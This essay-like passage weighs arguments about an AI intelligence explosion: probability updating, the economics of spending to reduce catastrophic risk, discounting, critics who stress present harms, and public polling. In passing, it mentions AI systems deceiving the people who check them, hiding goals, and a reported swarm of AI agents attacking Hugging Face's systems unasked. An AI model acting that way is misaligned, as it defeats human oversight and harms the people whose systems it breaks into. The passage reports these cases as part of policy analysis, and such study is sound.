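Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, distinguishes between ignoring a low objective chance and ignoring a low probability that reflects uncertainty about what the world is like. Studying a lottery ticket doesn't change its one in a million chance of winning, but a low estimate of the danger from AI could rise or fall a great deal as people learn more. Even someone who does nothing else about the danger therefore has some reason to keep checking whether the estimate has changed.

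Nobody can test the whole claim safely, because the test would be an intelligence explosion. But people can test parts of it. Suppose Dana starts with a 20 percent chance of an explosion, and decides to watch whether AI progress reaches four times its old rate by the end of 2027 without a matching rise in computing power. She thinks this has a 60 percent chance of happening if an explosion is coming and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. If she sees it, her estimate should rise to 43 percent:

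(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.43

If she doesn't see it, her estimate should fall to 11 percent. The inputs are still her own guesses, but she has committed to changing her mind, and other people can hold her to that.

Her estimate should also rise if AI systems began choosing fruitful research questions without help, or if improvements kept coming faster while the supply of chips stayed fixed. It should fall if each of several generations of AI did more of the research but progress got no faster, or if companies kept needing human experts to design new training tasks.

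The chance that an explosion would kill people is harder to test. Dana would have reason to worry more if more capable systems more often deceived the people checking them, and less if researchers could reliably find goals that others had hidden in AI systems, without being told what to look for. But a system that behaved well could be harmless or good at hiding its aims, and a test on today's AI may not apply to something far more capable. Dana should therefore be less confident in her 5 percent for this step than in her 20 percent for the explosion.

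### Putting a price on a 1 percent risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers what a country should spend to lower the danger, even if it cares only about people already alive. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when writing safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. If the danger is ten to twenty years away, that would justify spending 5 to 10 percent of income each year, provided the spending removes the whole risk.

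It almost certainly wouldn't, so Jones adjusts for how well the spending works:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of GDP to spend and δ is the risk. V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by what she consumes in a year, about 180 for an average American. η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. If η is 0.01 and the risk is 1 percent, the country should spend about 1.8 percent of its GDP.

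In his full model, Jones supposes that spending could remove at most half of the 1 percent risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. The best level of spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

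For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent. He doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

The larger figures are hard to reconcile with Jones's initial estimate that eliminating the removable half of the risk would be worth 60 percent of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158 percent of one year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that half. The model seems to subtract only one year's spending from people's consumption, even though the spending lasts ten years, which makes safety look about ten times cheaper than it is. The same problem would inflate the average from the simulations.

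A simpler calculation avoids this problem. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $8,500 per American. With a life valued at $10 million, that is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to just over 0.9 percent. The result therefore depends most on how much the spending would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured. The first few billion dollars would probably do more good than later ones, because the world now spends close to zero percent of its GDP on AI safety research, as Growiec and Prettner note.

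Growiec and Prettner find that even at a risk of about 1 percent, a planner acting for humanity would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid it. Their comparison assumes that this payment removes the danger completely, so it estimates the value of safety without showing how much a safety programme could reduce the risk.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work such as Jones's assumes a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm people, without examining its incentives to harm or help them. If the superintelligence had something to gain from people, the risk might be lower than Jones assumes. This possibility makes the incentives worth studying, but it is little reason to rely on them.

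In Gilson (2026), written for Stanford's business school, Jones says he can't give the exact figure but that the right one is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That claim is easier to defend than the 15.8 percent figure, but it is about government spending. Dana doesn't have $100,000 to spend on avoiding a 1 percent risk, and nothing she could buy on her own would remove it.

### Precaution when nobody trusts the number

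Some people would rather not base the decision on a probability at all. At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. This is a mild form of the precautionary principle. A stronger form would forbid a new technology until its makers show that it is safe.

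The strong form of the precautionary principle overlooks the risks of inaction. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that, taken seriously, it forbids every option, including the precaution itself. It would rule out building superintelligence, because nobody can show that doing so is safe. It would also rule out a ban, since people like Walter might die waiting for treatments, and the work might be left to whichever developers were most willing to break the ban. People who apply the principle only to the technology are ignoring these dangers.

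The mild form is more useful, because it lets a government act before it has a reliable probability but still requires it to weigh the drawbacks of acting. Often the government only needs to know whether the risk is above a certain level. Suppose a programme of independent safety tests would cost $1,000 per person in total and remove a tenth of the danger. If a life is valued at $10 million, the programme is worth paying for when the risk of death is above 1 in 1,000. People who put the risk at 1 percent and at 20 percent can both support it, though someone who puts it at 1 in 2,000 should want a cheaper programme. A long ban would have far greater drawbacks, including the loss of some of Walter's remaining years, so people who disagree about the risk would also disagree about the ban.

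## Whether it is too distant, and whether it crowds out present harms

Someone can agree that a danger is serious enough to worry about and still think it is too far away. Andrew Ng meant far away in time when he compared work against evil AI to fighting overpopulation on Mars. Other people mean that an intelligence explosion is mostly a problem for people who haven't been born yet, or that it ranks well below the problems people have now. Dana could be convinced that an explosion will come in her lifetime and still think that paying her rent is more urgent.

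### How a small yearly chance adds up

Suppose that in any year before an intelligence explosion happens, there is a 2 percent chance that it will. The 2 percent is an illustration and not a forecast. A person misses the explosion only if every remaining year of her life passes without one, so her chance of seeing it is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Here p is the yearly chance and n is the number of years she has left. Someone with 40 years left, which is about the world average, has a 55 percent chance of seeing an explosion. Walter, with 12 years left, has a 21 to 22 percent chance.

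| Yearly chance | Walter (12 years left) | World average (40 years left) | Dana (50 years left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 8% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 6% | 18% | 22% |
| 1% | 11% | 33% | 39% |
| 2% | 22% | 55% | 64% |
| 5% | 46% | 87% | 92% |

With a yearly chance of 0.2 percent, Dana would have almost a one in ten chance of seeing an explosion, even though the average wait would be 500 years, which sounds about as remote as Ng's crowded Mars. To dismiss an explosion as too distant, she would need evidence that it can't come soon, and a long average wait doesn't show that. Ng presumably did mean that it couldn't come soon, but that claim is much harder to defend now than when he made it.

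The yearly chance is unlikely to stay constant. Many of the forecasters who expect an explosion expect it within a few years. Suppose the chance is 10 percent a year for five years and 0.5 percent a year after that, because whatever prevented an explosion at first would probably keep preventing it. Dana then has a 53 percent chance of seeing one and Walter has a 43 percent chance, so his age makes little difference. If an explosion is instead impossible for the next 20 years and has a 4 percent chance each year after that, Dana's chance is 71 percent and Walter's is close to zero.

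### Discounting the future

A later disaster would also take fewer years from Dana's life. If an intelligence explosion killed her at 75, she would lose about 12 years instead of 50. Economists often also give less weight to later harms, as Bostrom did with later years of life. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a harm 40 years away counts for 31 percent as much as the same harm today. At a rate of 7 percent, it counts for less than 7 percent as much.

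The next table applies discounting to the 2 percent yearly chance. Each figure is the chance of an explosion today that would deserve the same weight as the chance of one during the person's life.

| Discount rate | Walter | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 64% |
| 3% | 18% | 37% |
| 7% | 14% | 22% |

Discounting lowers Dana's figure much more than Walter's, because most of her chance lies decades ahead. But neither figure becomes negligible, since an explosion could also come in the next few years.

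American agencies discount future benefits at rates between 2 and 7 percent. One justification is that money can earn a return in the meantime. If a government invests $100 at 3 percent, it will have $326 in 40 years, so it should wait if the same protection will still be available for less than that. Waiting makes sense for a sea wall against water that rises a few millimetres a year, but less sense when nobody knows when the danger will arrive and the protection takes years to develop.

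The other justification is that people prefer to have good things sooner. Dana is entitled to care more about next year than about 2066, as people do when they put off saving for a pension. It is harder to defend a government that discounts other people's deaths for the same reason. At a discount rate of 7 percent a year, one death today counts as much as 15 deaths in 40 years, although the people who would die then will want to live just as much.

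Some people reasonably discount the future because they may not live to see it. But the calculation for Dana already stops at the end of her expected life, so discounting it for the same reason would count her death twice.

Even with discounting, the acceptable risk can be very low. Growiec and Prettner use a discount rate of 3 percent and assume that advanced AI would raise economic growth to 30 percent a year. They find that a planner acting for humanity should develop it only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent. But their planner looks ahead forever, so that result won't persuade someone who cares only about people alive today.

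### Counting only people alive today

Critics often say that worrying about superintelligence depends on longtermism, the view that making the far future go well is among the most important things anyone can do. Bostrom's argument from 10^58 possible lives does depend on something like it. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think such arguments are no use to a democratic government, because many voters don't agree that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. A government that acted on these arguments would also have to demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens, such as cuts to pensions and medical care, for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction.

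Shulman and Thornley instead use the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's 2020 estimates of the risks over the next century: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. These combine to about 17 percent per century, or 1.85 percent per decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years would then be about 1 percent.

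In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a package of precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They estimate that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving about 180,000 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting for ten years at 7 percent. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone is $517 billion, more than the package would cost.

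Shulman and Thornley chose those assumptions to be cautious. If the package lowered the risk by 0.5 percentage points, and the government valued a life at $11.8 million and discounted at 3 percent, the benefit would be about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

The calculation shows that people can want governments to do more about catastrophes without caring about distant generations. It is less informative about AI, because most of the money would go to precautions such as vaccines, protective equipment and a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, and at most $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. Past pandemics are enough to justify the pandemic measures without a forecast of catastrophe, but AI has no comparable record. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century.

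On the cautious assumptions, and counting only Americans alive today, spending $10 billion on reducing AI risk is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe in the decade by about 1 in 50,000. Ord's estimate for AI implies a risk of about 1 percent per decade, so the spending would have to remove only about one five-hundredth of that risk. If the true risk is a hundred times smaller, the spending would have to remove nearly a fifth, and a sceptic could reasonably doubt that it would.

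A rough calculation for the whole world also supports spending to reduce the risk of extinction. A little over 8 billion people are alive, with about 40 years left on average, so extinction this year would destroy about 330 billion years of life. Suppose the risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 1 percent a century, and that a billion dollars would remove a hundredth of one year's risk. The money would then save 330,000 years of life on average, at about $3,000 each. If it did only a tenth as much good, each year of life would cost about $30,000.

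American health researchers often treat $50,000 as a reasonable price for a year of healthy life, so either price would be good value for a rich country's health budget. A donor could do better by giving to charities that hand out mosquito nets, which can save a young child's life for roughly $5,000, or less than $100 for each year of life. So concern for people alive today justifies some spending on extinction risks, but it doesn't make those risks the top priority.

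Anyone who counts only people alive today should also care less about a danger the later it comes. Those people gradually die, and the children who replace them don't count, so on this view extinction in 2150 would hardly be a loss. Few people would accept this reasoning elsewhere. If someone hides a bomb under a nursery school and sets it to go off in ten years, he does something terrible even though none of the victims has been born. A more plausible view counts everyone who will be alive when the danger arrives, and leaves out only the people who would never exist because of it.

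### What future generations add

Caring about people who may never exist changes which precautions look best. Shulman and Thornley give the example of refuges, well-stocked shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. Refuges would save very few of the people alive today, but they could make all later generations possible. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year for refuges, the government would have $1.65 billion annually, enough to build extensive ones. Refuges would be more useful against a pandemic than against a hostile superintelligence, which could presumably find them.

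Apart from refuges, Shulman and Thornley expect that a government devoted to future generations would reduce the risk of extinction only a little more than one that used ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The best precautions already pass a cost-benefit test, and each one leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose an engineered virus has a 10 percent chance of spreading, and a 10 percent chance of ending civilisation if it spreads, for a total risk of 1 percent. Halving either chance lowers the total by half a percentage point, but then halving the other lowers it by only another quarter of a point.

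That argument is convincing for pandemics, because people now and people later both want fewer of them. It is less convincing for AI, because one of the main precautions is delay, which could help future generations but deprive Walter of his chance of a cure. Concern for future people therefore matters most when deciding how long to wait, and it doesn't make an explosion more likely or bring it closer.

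### The harms that come first

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. It called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's latest model at the time. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) rejected the letter's priorities in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. Their well-known 2021 paper had described language models as "stochastic parrots" because the models put words together by probability without understanding them.

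Gebru and colleagues complain that the letter focuses on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addresses none of the harms that companies are already causing, such as exploiting workers, stealing data, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They want laws that make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their systems produce. They also want the people most affected to have a say, including gig workers, artists and migrants who face automated border checks. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have".

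The journal *Nature* took a similar position in a 2023 editorial called "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors compared talk of doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand. They thought the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna describe a US Senate meeting in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked those present for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. They think this question lets powerful people imagine themselves as heroes while ignoring threats to actual people. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters after a face-recognition system wrongly matched his photo to a thief's. After another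 false match, they held Porcha Woodruff for eleven hours when she was eight months pregnant. Teenagers use AI apps to make fake nude pictures of their classmates.

Bender and Hanna also see predictions of doom as a form of advertising. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender argues that people who expect AI to kill everyone and people who expect it to solve every problem hold the same position, "with just a different twist at the end". Both groups treat AI as immensely powerful and inevitable. Their book rejects joining forces with people who work on AI safety. The reason it gives, quoted in Hughey (2025), *‘The AI Con’ should be required reading on AI fears*, is that campaigners for racial and economic justice would constantly have to defend the importance of their own concerns.

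The critics' claim that powerful AI is imaginary has become hard to defend. Gebru and colleagues wrote in 2023, and Bender and Hanna finished their book in late 2024. Since then, AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, and a swarm of AI agents has attacked computer systems without being asked to. These events don't prove that a catastrophe is coming, and the harms on the critics' lists are still real. However capable AI becomes, the critics could be right that those harms get too little attention.

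In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) answers *Nature* with a rule from risk management: the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. For AI that might kill everyone, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights.

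Price's rule is a good reason not to ignore the danger, but it doesn't determine how much attention the danger should get. A legislature with a hundred hours for AI has to divide them between wrongful arrests and superintelligence. The best division depends on what each extra hour would achieve, and the first ten hours on a neglected problem usually achieve more than the last ten on a familiar one. Both sides can use this argument, because each thinks its own problem is the neglected one.

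### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the critics' complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read five about AI's present harms, the third read five about its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of The New York Times to keep the style consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they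 also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

If warnings of extinction distracted people from present harms, people who read them should have rated those harms as less serious than the group that read nothing. The table gives the differences between the two groups.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference after reading about extinction |
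|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42, just short of significant after correction |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11, not significant |

The correction allows for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested, some of which would appear to succeed by luck. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which did not recur in the larger third one. The third experiment's figures imply that any real fall was probably no more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

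People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post, cites the study to argue that worries about AI generally reinforce each other. The first experiment fits that idea, because reading about extinction also made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms. But that effect was weaker in the third experiment, so it is safest to conclude that five headlines about extinction barely changed how people saw present harms.

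Participants also saw only five headlines, very little compared with years of news coverage, and answered the questions in the same session. A more basic problem is that the ratings didn't require them to choose between concerns. Someone can rate both wrongful arrests and extinction 8 out of 10, but a senator has to divide limited time between them. Bender and Hanna's complaint is largely about lawmakers and investors, and the experiments didn't test how those groups divide their time or money.

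There is little evidence on whether warnings about AI catastrophe draw lawmakers and funders away from present harms. Schumer held nine forums on AI and asked about doom at the eighth, which suggests it wasn't his main concern. Shulman and Thornley put spending on preventing an AI catastrophe at less than $100 million a year. That total has probably grown since, but such a small amount can't have taken much from other causes, except perhaps at a few universities and charities that fund both kinds of work. A better test would count hearings, bills and grants on each subject before and after the warnings became prominent.

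### Measures that serve both concerns

Some laws would help with both present harms and more distant dangers, which weakens the case for choosing between them. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 TIME article, Brauner and Chan argue that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

The two sides' demands overlap more than their language suggests. Gebru and colleagues want companies to disclose how they build their systems, and Amodei wants independent evaluators to have the same access as employees. An inspector with that access could check whether a system treats Black applicants unfairly and whether it behaves differently when nobody is watching. If companies had to report serious incidents, regulators would hear about both false arrests and AI agents that break into other people's computers. Making companies pay for the damage their products do would give them a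 reason to guard against both kinds of harm.

Slowing the race to build bigger models could also serve both sides. Bender and Hanna, quoted in Walters's *The ouroboros of hype* (2025), object to the "mad dash towards ever-larger models" because training and running them uses so much energy. They would therefore have reason to welcome a slower pace, even though they don't believe the models could become superintelligent.

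Other measures help with only one of the dangers. A pause in training new models wouldn't prevent arrests based on face-recognition systems already in use, and banning police use of face recognition wouldn't stop an AI system from pursuing goals that nobody intended. Research on controlling a superintelligence also needs different skills from research on discrimination in hiring, so the same grant usually can't pay for both.

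Money is probably the easier part of this conflict to resolve. The $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI over ten years comes to about $3 a year for each American, and a government could spend that without cutting civil rights enforcement. Lawmakers' time is harder to expand. If they passed the shared measures first, people like Williams and Woodruff would get some protection without having to wait for an agreement about superintelligence.

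## Whether the idea is too abstract for people to grasp or act on

Lawmakers seldom make time for a subject that voters don't raise, and voters are unlikely to raise something they can't picture. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would change society in ways nobody could imagine. Someone who could picture the change might still decide that a care worker or a pensioner has no influence over it. If ordinary people can't picture an intelligence explosion, or can't influence it, premise 5 of the argument fails.

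### Distance and scale

Psychologists call something psychologically distant when it feels remote from a person's own life. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* lists four kinds of distance: in time, in space, between oneself and others, and between real events and imagined or improbable ones. An intelligence explosion is distant from Dana in all four ways. It may be decades off, it would start in a few companies' data centres, the people involved lead very different lives from hers, and it may never happen.

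Making the danger feel closer may not get more people to act on it. Climate campaigners have often tried this, but *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) found little evidence that distance was the main obstacle. Opinion polls show that most people already think climate change is happening now and nearby. People who see it as more distant don't necessarily do less about it, and making it feel closer doesn't reliably get them to do more.

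Later evidence supports the remedy slightly more. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* cites an experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries that compared 11 ways of changing minds. Making climate change feel closer did the most to strengthen people's belief that it threatens society. But Vlasceanu and colleagues, who ran the experiment, report in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024) that this belief rose by only about 2 percent. None of the 11 methods got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees.

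An experiment on AI had a similar result. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told different groups of American adults that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that earlier dates generally did not make the 2,440 participants more worried about jobs, or more willing to support a basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about losing a job, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), perhaps because it was easier to believe. A campaigner who warns of an earlier date may therefore lose enough credibility to offset the added urgency, though a near date would probably sound less far-fetched now than in early 2024.

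People also respond weakly to scale. In a survey by William Desvousges and colleagues, people were willing to pay about $80 on average to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Someone who responds this way may be hardly more troubled by eight billion deaths than by eight million.

People also tend to underestimate compound growth, which *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) lists among the barriers to explaining recursive self-improvement. Suppose something grows from 1 to 2 in a month. Someone who expects it to keep adding 1 each month will predict 13 after a year, but if it keeps doubling it will reach 4,096. In an intelligence explosion each doubling would also take less time than the last, so even someone who understood compound growth could guess far too low.

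### How bad people think extinction would be

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested how people think about human extinction. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Schubert and his colleagues then asked these people whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised a version of this comparison, thought the difference between the second and third was far greater, because extinction also prevents all later generations.

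Most people disagreed with Parfit, but their answers depended heavily on how the researchers described the case. The table gives the share who thought the step from 80 to 100 percent was the greater loss.

| Version of the question | British public | American public |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
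| With a reminder about humanity's long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity has a wonderful future unless everyone dies | 77% | 67% |

The public's usual answer doesn't come from misunderstanding the numbers. If 80 percent of eight billion people died, that would be 6.4 billion deaths, and killing the rest would add 1.6 billion, so anyone who counts only deaths should find the first loss greater. People left out the future, and adding a few sentences about it doubled the share who agreed with Parfit. The case for Dana's concern doesn't rely on future generations. In a smaller American sample, 78 percent said that human extinction would be bad.

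People set a high bar, however, for making extinction prevention the top priority. For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked Americans in 2022 how likely extinction was within a hundred years, from any cause. The median answer was 5 percent, but the median American said the chance would have to be 30 percent before preventing extinction should be society's very highest priority. In China, the corresponding figures were 15 and 40 percent.

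Coleman and colleagues tried to change people's priorities in two ways. In one experiment, they first asked people how likely it would have to be that everyone in a city of a million would die before that risk became the top priority. Considering the city first lowered the probability people required for human extinction from 20 to 9.5 percent, but they ranked extinction no higher against healthcare, education and other issues. In another experiment, spending 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected value didn't change people's priorities either, and it lowered their median estimate of the danger from 12 to 5 percent.

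So people don't seem to set their priorities by multiplying probabilities and losses. Their answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction on its own, 63 percent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. When another group had to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The argument in five premises requires only that people give extinction some concern, and a person who ranks it sixth may still do so.

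### Which messages change minds

An hour of explanation can persuade some newcomers. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physics teacher Greg Kestin then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked more. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared survey answers from 89 people who responded both before and after the event. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies went largely unimpeded.

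The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Among the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before, it rose by 12 percentage points, and nobody lowered their estimate. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and Soares co-wrote both the book and the study. The result is reasonable evidence that newcomers can follow the argument, but weak evidence that it is correct, because a good speaker could produce the same shift with a bad argument.

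Most people will never go to such a talk, and short messages about extinction do badly. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last overall. This method only compares messages with each other, so the lowest-ranked messages may still have persuaded some people. The four researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, though campaigners have good reason to want to know which messages work.

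Hearing about a real incident may persuade people who are unmoved by warnings. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their moment-by-moment reactions to scripts about AI. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) describes a first script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophic risks no longer struck them as scaremongering.

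Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random, and it changed other parts of the script too, so the incident may not explain all of the difference in how people responded. Participants also talked about *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This suggests that they could picture a machine out of control, though perhaps not the kind researchers have in mind, and films about killer robots don't explain why a laboratory's pace of research matters.

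People can support precautions without picturing any of this. Homeowners buy fire insurance without knowing how a fire spreads through a roof. In the first round, participants backed six measures, such as government safety tests and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. In the group that read no political statement, only 24 percent knew that systems like ChatGPT work by prediction, but 64 percent wanted politicians to act on AI and automation.

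### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

In a national survey from September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of American adults said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 38 percent were very concerned. That wording is easy to agree with, since even someone who put the chance at 1 percent could honestly say the possibility concerned her.

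Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports a Politico poll of over 2,000 adults in which about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17 percent were almost certain of it. Only 26 percent thought that AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt. Seventy percent of Kamala Harris voters saw at least a moderate chance, as did 60 percent of Trump voters, a smaller gap than one might expect.

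When a Quinnipiac University poll asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Someone very worried about both had to leave one out, so the result doesn't show that people reject the usual warnings about runaway AI. An intelligence explosion could increase both dangers, and a small group using AI to seize power would be an example of the first.

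Other surveys have found broadly similar views. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that the public wants to slow development but not stop it. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

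The communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence by name, defining it as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58 percent opposed companies building it. Of these polls, this one comes closest to asking about an intelligence explosion, but someone can oppose superintelligence without having a view on whether AI will soon improve itself.

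### Serious worry, low priority

Voters who fear AI don't necessarily treat it as a top issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, in which 27 percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. Only about 7 percent of that group listed AI among their two most important issues, compared with about 5 percent of everyone else.

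The 27 percent is much lower than Politico's two thirds, but the two results are compatible, because a voter who puts the chance at 20 percent could call it moderate without calling it likely.

A low ranking in a poll doesn't show that people don't care about AI. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 4 percent of voters named AI as the first or second most important issue facing the country. Only 2 percent named education, and few people would conclude from this that Americans don't care about schools. Voters who can name only two issues usually pick ones that are hurting them now. Both surveys also predate Amodei's September call for a slowdown, so AI may have moved up the list since.

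The petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues is a better test because it gave people a chance to act. The researchers asked people whether they would sign one of three petitions about the economic effects of automation and AI, then gave them a link to it on Change.org. Almost 43 percent said they would sign, but only about 3 percent did. Such gaps between intention and action are common. Still, 3 percent of the population would be nearly seven million signatures in the United States and over three million in Germany. Reading an optimistic or balanced political statement about AI lowered the share of people willing to sign by about 3 percentage points, which may be one reason politicians have been slow to take up the subject.

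Surveys outside the United States show much the same mixture. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which employs two members of the Trippenbach team, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Overall, 57 percent worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships, but respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. That survey is now a year and a half old, and nearly all the polls from autumn 2026 are American, so nobody knows whether Poles or Kenyans have grown as worried as Americans.

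Worry about one's own job may come closer to guiding people's choices. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found that the average American worker put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20 percent. If that came true, over 30 million people would lose their jobs, far more than AI has displaced so far. Yet in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults from February and March, only 28 percent were very or somewhat worried about their own job or hours. Someone who really expected a one in five chance of losing their job would presumably be worried, so at least some of the workers' estimates must be loose ways of saying "it could happen".

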